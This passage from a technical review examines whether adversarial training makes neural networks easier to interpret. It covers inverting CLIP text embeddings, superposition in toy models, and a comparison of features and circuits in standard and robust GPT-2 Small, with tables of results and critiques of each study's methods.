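The original caption would score exactly 1. The search algorithm comes from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, and works as follows:

1. Pick random tokens and copy their embeddings into a list of adjustable vectors.
2. Find the real token nearest to each adjustable vector, and run the encoder on those tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to the real tokens' embeddings.
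4. Move the adjustable vectors along that gradient, and return to step 2.
5. After 3,000 rounds, output the nearest real tokens.

An example with invented embeddings shows why the algorithm needs two sets of vectors. Suppose "not" is at (0.1, 0.2), "good" is at (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient at "not" is (0.9, 0.3). Each round moves the adjustable vector by a tenth of the gradient. After one round, the vector is at (0.19, 0.23), and the nearest token is still "not". After six rounds, it is at (0.64, 0.38), which is closer to "good", so the token changes. Without the adjustable copy, the algorithm would return to "not" after every round and never reach "good".

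Every round up to the switch uses the gradient at "not", so the search works well only if the gradient at one token is a reasonable guide to what happens at another. The first-order estimate of a token swap relies on the same assumption.

The table shows the results for three sizes of CLIP, each named after the vision transformer paired with its text encoder. Word recall is the percentage of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the reconstruction, and token recall is the same for tokens. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences match, so it depends on word order.

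| Text encoder | Training | Similarity | Word recall | Token recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Standard | 0.89 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Robust | 0.95 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Standard | 0.86 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | Robust | 0.93 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | Standard | 0.94 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | Robust | 0.96 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 12.2 |

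The robust encoders did better on every measure. Their word recall was 11.1 to 15.5 points higher, which means one or two more words recovered from a ten-word caption. Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between random starting points, but a gain of this size in all three models is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the captions was "A cat in between two cars in a parking lot". From the standard ViT-g/14 encoder, the search recovered "cat sitting through parked parking lot ?) alongside two two cars". From the robust encoder, it recovered "cat sits in an parking lot between two cars either )." The cat, the cars and the parking lot appear in both, but the cat is between the cars only in the text from the robust encoder. In other published examples, the extra words recovered from the robust encoder included "hotel", "bedroom" and "computers", so the gain isn't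 limited to prepositions.

Word order is mostly lost, even with robust encoders. For the caption "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open", the text recovered from the robust ViT-g/14 encoder's embedding was "an clean and white kitchen with windows thwindows", which describes the kitchen as white instead of the windows. The standard encoder's version swapped the two adjectives, giving a white kitchen and clean windows. Both versions contain six of the caption's nine different words, so they score the same on word recall.

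Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the BLEU scores are low because CLIP models tend to treat a caption as a bag of words, as earlier research had found. That is plausible, since the objects named in a caption are often enough to match it with the right photograph. But stray tokens such as "thwindows" also break up matching sequences, so some of the low scores may come from these tokens rather than from scrambled word order.

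### Images recovered from a text prompt

The contrast between standard and robust CLIP models is much sharper in images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder to resist pixel perturbations of up to 4/255. One of their two training methods, FARE, has the same objective as LEAF, with altered pixels in place of altered characters. The other, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered photographs with the right class names.

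They then embedded a text prompt with CLIP's text encoder, started from a nearly uniform grey image, and used 500 gradient steps to bring the image's embedding closer to the prompt's. With a robust image encoder, the resulting image had clearly recognisable features of what the prompt described, including famous paintings and public figures. With a standard encoder, the result was mostly noise.

In this experiment, the text only sets the target, and the gradients run through the image encoder to the pixels. The result therefore extends the earlier findings on image classifiers to a model that represents many more concepts, but it doesn't show anything about gradients with respect to text.

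A related experiment shows what goes wrong in the standard encoder. Croce and colleagues tried to rebuild 100 photographs from their image embeddings. They measured how similar each rebuilt image was to the original using both the encoder that had guided the reconstruction and DINO, a separate image encoder with ordinary training.

| Encoder used for the search | Similarity by the same encoder | Similarity by DINO |
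|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The search on the standard encoder found an image whose embedding almost matched the photograph's, but the image was still noise. The failure therefore comes from the encoder rather than the search, because the encoder maps noise and the photograph to nearly the same embedding.

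However, a standard CLIP encoder also produced recognisable content when the researchers optimised 32 randomly altered views of the image together, shifting it, changing its colours or cutting parts out. The robust encoders' images were still clearly better. The random alterations probably cancel out much of the noise, as in SmoothGrad.

### How much an easier search explains

The text experiment has no result equivalent to the 0.99. Every search for a caption ended at a similarity below 1, and the searches on standard encoders ended further below it. The reconstructions from standard encoders may be worse because these encoders give captions and nonsense similar embeddings, or just because the search got stuck sooner.

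The table of caption results gives some evidence that the search matters. The standard ViT-g/14 encoder reached a similarity of 0.94, about the same as the robust versions of the two smaller models. Its word recall was only 3 to 5 points below theirs, much less than the gaps between standard and robust encoders of the same size. But its BLEU score was less than half of theirs, so similarity doesn't fully explain the results.

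This comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and a similarity of 0.94 may not mean the same thing in each. If robust training packs embeddings closer together, high similarities become easier to reach. In a side experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of ten class names moved closer together when they trained without the rule about dictionary words.

In ordinary language models, the amount of text recovered can depend greatly on how extensive the search is, even when the model stays the same. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token texts from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Small. Raising the limit on gradient steps per token from 250 to 2,000 increased the share of exact recoveries from about 14% to 84%. When they also checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens at each position instead of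 2,000, the share reached 97.5%.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, tried the algorithm used in the LEAF experiment on 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small. It recovered none of the tokens, while their own algorithm, SIPIT, recovered every prompt exactly.

In GPT-2, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover text one token at a time. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. With random guesses, the method also recovered everything but took about 140 times as long. Gradients in a standard language model can therefore be a very good guide to the right token, at least when guesses can be checked one position at a time.

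Both GPT-2 experiments had the advantage of separate activations for every token, whereas CLIP gives one vector for the whole caption. But *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) recovered text from single vectors too. It trained a model to guess the text, embed the guess, and revise it after comparing that embedding with the target. The model recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from the embeddings of a standard encoder.

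*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the same method to current commercial encoders. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. These encoders were not trained for robustness, and an exact match requires the right word order. However, the trained models' own knowledge of English helps them put words in a likely order. The encoders were also built for searching text, so CLIP's encoder may keep less information about the text.

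Standard encoders can therefore hold far more of a text than a simple gradient search extracts. The LEAF result most likely means that robust training made the information easier to reach rather than adding more. It may even remove some, since it teaches the encoder to treat "photo" and "bhoto" alike.

An easier search still reflects a change in the encoder. It suggests that the gradient at one token now better predicts the effect of other tokens, which would also make token-swap estimates more accurate. Nobody has measured those estimates on the LEAF encoders, though. It is also unclear whether the training needs adversarial edits or whether random typing errors would work as well. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained encoders on random edits for other tests, but they report inversion results only for the final robust encoders.

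### Whether the encoders are more interpretable

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that their robust encoders are "more easily invertible and interpretable". The experiment supports the claim about invertibility, but the claim about interpretability goes well beyond the evidence.

The reconstructions are readable partly because of the method. Its last step replaces every vector with a token from the vocabulary, so even a useless gradient would produce tokens rather than the kind of static that comes from a standard image encoder. Standard CLIP models also do reasonably well. Wen and colleagues used one to find prompts that matched photographs, and got a mixture of gibberish and relevant words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture of both. Robust training therefore improved on gradients that already led to some of the right words.

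Recovering an input is also different from understanding what a model does with it. An encoder that copied the caption's letters into its vector would be perfectly invertible, but that wouldn't explain how a system using the vector chooses a photograph. In practice, SIPIT can recover GPT-2 Small's prompts exactly, but researchers still have to work out the model's circuits connection by connection.

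Nikolaou and colleagues see a more modest benefit for interpretability. A researcher who fails to find some fact about the input in a language model's activations can rule out missing information as the reason. This holds for standard models, so it isn't a reason to prefer robust ones.

Inversion also doesn't show which information in an embedding a classifier uses, as an attribution would. Recovering "parking lot" from an embedding shows that the embedding contains those words, but a classifier that uses the embedding to detect animals might depend entirely on "cat". To check, researchers would have to compute attributions for the classifier and test them. The LEAF experiment didn't do this or examine features or circuits inside the encoders.

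The result may also not carry over to models that generate text. CLIP's text encoders are far smaller than current language models, and they learn to match captions with pictures, which often depends little on word order. A language model has to predict different words after "the dog chased the" and "chased the dog the", so a robust version that kept the words but lost their order would predict text poorly.

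## Superposition in toy models and small networks

The fact that robust text encoders are easier to invert reveals little about how they store features. The main reason to expect simpler internals in a robust model is the hypothesis that adversarial examples exploit interference between features in superposition. This interference is usually small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a perturbation whose many small effects add up. If attacks work this way, adversarial training should reduce how much features share dimensions, leaving researchers with fewer or cleaner features to untangle.

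### Interference in two dimensions

The toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. With five features, two dimensions and features that are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When features are rarely active, it can represent all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

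If the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart, switching feature 1 on at strength 1 gives a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a constant of −0.31 removes the positive ones but also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. This works reasonably well as long as two features are rarely active together.

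Suppose an attacker tries to raise the reading of feature 1 by changing the input by a total length of 0.1, moving values up or down. The best attack raises feature 1 by 0.063 and its two neighbours by 0.020 each, and lowers the other two features by 0.051 each. Before the constant and the ReLU, the reading rises by 0.158, and more than half of that comes from the four unrelated features. If the features didn't overlap, the same attacker could raise the reading by only 0.1. For directions of length 1 spread evenly over the space, overlap multiplies the largest possible rise by the square root of the number of features per dimension, which is $\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$ here.

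The original experiments in 2022 found the same pattern in trained toy networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Adversarial training in the toy network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, enlarged the toy network to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 versions on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time, because rarer features lead to more superposition. To estimate the number of features per dimension, they added up the squares of all the weights and divided by the number of dimensions:

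$$\Phi=\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}$$

Each learned feature has a direction of length roughly 1, so the sum of squares is roughly the number of learned features. Networks with a higher $\Phi$ were generally more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack. The trend had one unexplained dip, where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These robust networks had a lower $\Phi$ than standard networks at the same sparsity. In one pair they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. The robust networks were also harder to attack than expected from their $\Phi$, so robustness seems to depend on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

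Both measures would also fall if adversarial training only made the directions shorter. Shortening every direction by 29% would halve $\Phi$ and halve the interference without removing any features or changing the angles between directions. Adversarial training would be expected to shorten directions, because shorter ones weaken the effect of any perturbation.

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet at $\ell_2$ radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active features per input, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But if a robust classifier's activations varied along only a few directions, a few SAE features could reconstruct them well even if many real features overlapped in those directions.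 Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested this measure for confounds.

Attacks on the ResNet also activated more SAE features. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. Interference could explain the large rise, but so could the SAE itself, since an SAE trained on ordinary images may respond erratically to activations unlike those in its training data.

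### Attacks on a toy classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network that chooses between $k$ classes. Each input lists the evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then scores each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. Because the researchers can calculate the correct answer for any input, they know whether an attack has caused a mistake or changed the correct answer.

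The most efficient $\ell_2$ attack for raising the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

In practice, the network represented the evidence for class $i$ along nearly the same direction, $w_i$, that it used to score that class. The attack therefore changed the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t-w_s)$.

Suppose class 1 has direction (1, 0), class 2 has direction (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives zero for class 3, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If class 3 instead has direction (0.71, −0.71), the formula gives −1.41 for class 3, −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most. That change would look like meaningless noise to a person, because the evidence for class 3 doesn't affect whether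 class 1 beats class 2.

Successful PGD attacks closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, while random directions had similarities of about zero. This match is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it seems, because the formula in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack should follow it even without superposition. An independent replication confirmed that attacks still matched the formula in networks with a separate dimension for every class, though they failed to fool the network. Random directions that did fool the network had similarities of 0.21 to 0.64 with the formula, which makes them a fairer baseline than random directions in general.

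The effect of packing more classes into the same space is better evidence. The table shows the percentage of inputs that Stevinson and colleagues' networks classified correctly under attack.

| Size of the network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The replication found the same trend with somewhat different numbers. With ten classes in five dimensions, for example, accuracy under attack was 70.5%, compared with 87.2% in the original paper. The replicators attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which uses random starting points and restarts. The original paper describes both, but its released code omits them.

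Results from real image classifiers are less favourable to the hypothesis. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how much the ten class directions overlapped and how well these overlaps predicted an attack's effect on the classes not directly involved.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation with attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attack at 2/255 |
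|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the classes overlapped a lot, the overlaps predicted the attacks very well. But reducing the overlap to a fifth barely improved accuracy under attack. Superposition in earlier layers could have caused the remaining vulnerability, since the experiment changed only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. They didn't study how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

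### Which features adversarial training removes

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition*, Elimadi (2026) returned to the reconstruction network with 100 features in 20 dimensions and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. This largely avoids the problem with $\Phi$, because shortening every direction slightly would not change the count. Robust networks dropped more features than standard networks did when features were inactive 78% to 90% of the time, a range Elimadi chose because the effect appeared consistently there. When features were active more often, both kinds of network dropped most of them, and when features were very rare, both kept them all.

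Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at all four sparsity levels tested. The standard network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

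The scaling nearly guarantees this result. It makes a strong feature 30 times larger than a weak one, so the strong feature's squared error counts 900 times as much. The attack is also much larger than a weak feature. In Elimadi's data code, features that are inactive 90% of the time have values between 0.9 and 1 when active. After scaling, an active weak feature is about 0.19 and an active strong one is about 5.7. The perturbation radius is a tenth of the average length of an input vector, or about 0.9.

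An attacker who puts the whole perturbation on one weak feature can therefore change it by nearly five times its normal value. A network that copies the altered value has a squared error of about 0.8, while one that ignores the feature has an error of only about 0.04. For a strong feature, copying still gives an error of about 0.8, but ignoring it gives an error of about 32. Adversarial training was therefore likely to drop the weak features and keep the strong ones. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that ordinary training keeps, but the scaling largely determined which ones.

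The experiment without scaling also doesn't quite fit Elimadi's explanation. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was weaker than the others, yet adversarial training still removed some. A more likely reason here is that removing them reduced interference between the remaining features.

Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept, but the printed formula can't support this. It computes interference from $WW^\top$, where $W$ has 20 rows and 100 columns. The result is a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, so it yields 20 totals instead of one for each of the 100 features. Comparing features requires $W^\top W$, which is 100 by 100. The text describes adding up the interference of each column, so the formula may just be a misprint.

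Even with the right formula, the comparison would be hard to interpret because Elimadi rescaled the weights before measuring interference. If the rescaling gave every feature the same length, it also magnified the dropped features, whose near-zero weights may have been little more than leftovers from training.

### When adversarial training adds features

Adversarial training can also increase the number of features, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

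They counted features with an SAE. If $z_{i,s}$ is the strength of SAE feature $i$ on input $s$, the feature's share of all activation is

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the rarely used features count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. Values above 1 mean that features must share dimensions. On toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

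Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers with PGD at several radii and compared the number of effective features with that of a standard network.

| Network and task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Up to twice as many |
| All ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One layer with 8 units or filters, MNIST | Fewer on every task |
| One layer with 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | More, even with ten classes |
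| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |
| The same late layers at a quarter of the width | No increase |

They report that adversarial training adds features, possibly as extra defences, when a network has plenty of capacity for its task, and removes features when capacity is scarce. The results shifted towards removal on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder to classify than MNIST.

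The pattern has exceptions. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and moderate adversarial training sometimes added features that stronger training then removed. The measure also depends on the SAE's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the SAE split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Even then, if adversarial training changes the size of the activations, the same penalty may affect the two networks differently.

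This seems to contradict the ResNet-18 results from Gorton and Lewis, but both results could be right. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 has much less capacity to spare on ImageNet. Also, $F$ depends on how many features a network uses across the whole dataset, while the SAE error depends on how well a few features reconstruct a single input. A network that used 1,000 features across the dataset but only one per image would have a high $F$, yet an SAE could reconstruct its activations almost perfectly.

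### Whether single-meaning features make models robust

If superposition causes vulnerability, giving each feature its own neuron should make a model more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested a related idea by comparing ordinary features with monosemantic ones, which each respond to one kind of thing. They got monosemantic features either from an SAE or from a training method that allows only non-negative outputs. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using correct or mostly wrong labels. The percentages of correct answers were:

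| Features | Correct training labels | 90% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 34.4 |
| From an SAE | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| From non-negative training | 66.7 | 48.1 |

Monosemantic features also helped when the researchers added random noise to the test images. In a toy network with 40 features and 20 dimensions, monosemantic features did worse than superposed ones on clean data but better when the data had noise or wrong labels.

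None of the main experiments used an adversarial attack, which is a much harder test than random noise. Their results support a link between monosemantic features and robustness in a broad sense, but do not show whether such features protect against attackers. Features with clear meanings can still be easy to attack. For example, Li, Srinivas and colleagues switched off chosen SAE features in Gemma 2 with one-token edits.

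Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using both ordinary LoRA and a version with sparser updates. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safety training. After training on film reviews, the average harm score of the model's responses rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with ordinary LoRA but fell to 3.53 with the sparse version. After training on general instructions, the two versions scored almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04. The researchers measured how sparse the updates were, but not whether each of the model's features had a single meaning.

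### Fewer features or less knowledge

A robust network with fewer features gives a researcher less to study, but it may also represent less information. Elimadi's robust toy network keeps 30 features in 20 dimensions, so it has fewer to fit in than a network that keeps all 100, but it can't reconstruct the other 70. Deleting 70 features from a standard network would simplify it in the same way.

Whether the loss matters depends on what those features were. If they were the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, losing them would remove some of the parts of the model that are hardest to interpret. The toy networks can't test this because their features are only numbered inputs, and a weak feature is no harder to understand than a strong one.

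The number of features is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to interpret. A thousand features with clear meanings could be easier to study than a hundred that overlap. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks with more features may have replaced shortcuts with richer features closer to human concepts. They did not test whether people found the features easier to understand.

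A useful control would be a smaller standard network that performs as well on clean inputs as the robust one. If it had equally few features, the robust network's apparent simplicity would come from lost ability and not from robustness. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi made this comparison.

None of these studies examined the internals of an adversarially trained language model. Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues, and Elimadi worked with images or synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues used a language model but didn't train it to resist attacks. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features in Pythia-70M, a conventionally trained model, and found about 5,600 in one layer. SAE comparisons of standard and robust versions of GPT-2 provide more direct evidence.

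Language models may well have little capacity to spare, because predicting text draws on many rare facts. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens using 4,096 dimensions. If the pattern in small image networks also held for language models, adversarial training would remove features from such a model. It would probably remove rare features, since losing them raises the average loss very little. The model might then be easier to study on everyday text but store fewer obscure names and dates.

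## Standard and robust language models compared from the inside

In 2026, Elimadi trained standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small and compared their features and circuits. This seems to be the only study so far to compare both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* had listed such a comparison as an objective two years earlier. In the main comparison, the robust model used fewer features and needed far fewer connections to reproduce nearly all of a behaviour, but more connections to reproduce 70% of it. It also did worse on a task involving years.

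### Training the models

Elimadi started from OpenAI's original GPT-2 Small and trained seven copies on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard copy only learned to predict the next token. The other six also learned to do so under attack, by minimising

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked text, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.5.

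The attack is ten steps of projected gradient descent on the token embeddings, starting from a random point near each one. The perturbation radius is 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. Even a 10% perturbation is too small to turn most tokens into others. For two embeddings of average length, it can move one closer to the other than to its own original position only if their cosine similarity is above 0.98.

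A model can appear robust just because the attack is weak. Elimadi had seen this in an earlier model trained from scratch against a one-step attack. Its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step one. The new models' losses under the two attacks therefore had to differ by at most 0.10, and four of the six models met this requirement. The most robust, with $\alpha=0.5$ and a radius of 10%, became the main robust model. The ten-step attack raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. This means the attack divided the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 in the robust model and 5.2 in the standard one.

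The check rules out the earlier model's failure, but it used the same ten-step attack as training. Stronger attacks, or edits to real text, might do more damage. There is some theoretical support for expecting protection to carry over to attacks on the inputs. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training with larger embedding perturbations lowers an upper bound on the error under such attacks.

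A fair comparison of circuits requires models that are about equally good at the task, which here was the name-completion test with Mary and John, known as indirect object identification (IOI). All seven models chose the right name on 99.4–99.6% of 1,000 prompts. Elimadi started from a finished model because a standard model trained from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens was right only 55.4% of the time.

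The robust models scored lower than the standard ones on the year-comparison task, also called Greater-Than. After a prompt such as "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the next two digits should be above 41. The score is the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the same or earlier years. The original GPT-2 Small scored 0.706, the standard copy 0.671 and the main robust model 0.442. The other robust models scored between 0.500 and 0.609, and the more robust ones generally scored lower.

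One possible reason is that neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings, so a model that learns to ignore small changes in embeddings may also become worse at telling 41 from 43. Elimadi did not test this. Embedding noise had a drawback here that it usually did not have in the older text classifiers, and the near-perfect IOI scores did not reveal it.

### Activations and features

The first measure was how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reconstruct the activations entering block 8 of the model's 12 blocks. Elimadi trained three SAEs on each model with the same settings. The mean squared error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. Every SAE trained on the robust model had a lower error than every SAE trained on the standard model.

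The gap grew to about 12% after Elimadi rescaled every token's activations to the same length. So the result isn't explained by the effect possible in toy networks, where a measure of superposition could fall just because adversarial training had shortened the feature directions.

Another explanation is harder to dismiss. Activations that vary mostly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct, even if the features themselves still overlap. Elimadi measured this by ranking the directions in each layer by their variance and fitting

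$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\beta}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the direction ranked $i$. A larger $\beta$ means that the variance falls off faster. Averaged over layers, $\beta$ rose from 0.923 in the standard model to 0.987 in the robust one. With those values, the 100th direction has 11.9% of the variance of the 10th in the standard model and 10.3% in the robust one.

Elimadi takes this as confirmation that the simpler representation isn't an artefact of the SAEs, which is fair because the calculation doesn't use them. But the result also means that the SAE error may be lower because the activations are more compressed, not because the features are cleaner. SAEs trained on random versions of both models would have been a useful baseline.

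The second measure was the number of SAE features active at the relevant positions in the IOI prompts (the three names and the final token). It fell by 26%, from 1,612 to 1,196, and on the year task it fell from 563 to 360. The table compares all seven models using averages over three SAEs, so its figures differ slightly from those for single SAEs.

| Model | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | Features active on IOI |
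|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 |
| Radius 5%, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 |
| Radius 7.5%, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 |
| Radius 10%, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 |
| Radius 5%, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 |
| Radius 7.5%, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 |
| Radius 10%, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 |

The number of features fell steadily as the models became more robust, but the SAE error did not. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust but also raised the error. Elimadi describes these increases as small irregularities between neighbouring settings, but they occurred at all three radii. All the robust models still had a lower error than the standard one, so the direction of the main result holds.

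The feature count includes every feature that became active on at least one prompt. The robust model's smaller total means that its SAE reused the same features more often across prompts with different names and wording. It doesn't mean that fewer features were active on each token, because the SAEs kept that number at about 32 on ordinary text.

That could be because the features are more general, which would help a researcher, or because the robust model makes fewer distinctions, for example between similar names. IOI wouldn't reveal such a loss, because the model only has to choose between two names in the prompt. Looking at what the features represent might settle this, but Elimadi counted them without asking people to judge their meaning.

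Elimadi also estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the right name. The top 343 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution in the standard model, and the top 276 did in the robust model. These were 21% and 23% of the active features, so attribution was no more concentrated in the robust model, which had fewer active features overall. Elimadi then switched off the most important features one at a time and measured how much the model's whole output changed. The results depended on which SAE was used, and one of the three IOI comparisons gave the opposite result.

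### Circuit size

The third measure bears most directly on how hard a behaviour is to reverse-engineer. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Elimadi scored the 32,491 connections between them with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For a connection $e$ that carries activation $a_e$, the score is

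$$s_e=\big(a_e^{\text{clean}}-a_e^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\nabla_{a_e}Y(x_j)$$

Here $Y$ is again the gap between the two names' scores, and the $x_j$ are five points on the line between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. The circuit of size $k$ consists of the $k$ connections with the largest absolute scores.

The table shows the number of connections in the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness. The last two columns come from a second pair of models that Elimadi trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text.

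| Circuit faithfulness | Standard | Main robust model | Other five robust models | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

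At 90% and 95%, every robust model needed fewer connections than its standard counterpart. At 70%, the standard model needed fewer in the main comparison, but the order reversed on FineWeb. At 95%, all the robust models needed 2,000 connections, so there is no sign that stronger adversarial training shrinks the circuit further.

These numbers are rough because Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the one before. A reported size of 4,000 means the threshold is above 2,000 and at most 4,000. The main robust model's advantage could therefore be from about 2 to 8 times at 90%, and about 4 to 16 times at 95%.

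The faithfulness scores themselves show more of what happened in the main comparison:

| Connections | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | −9% |
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

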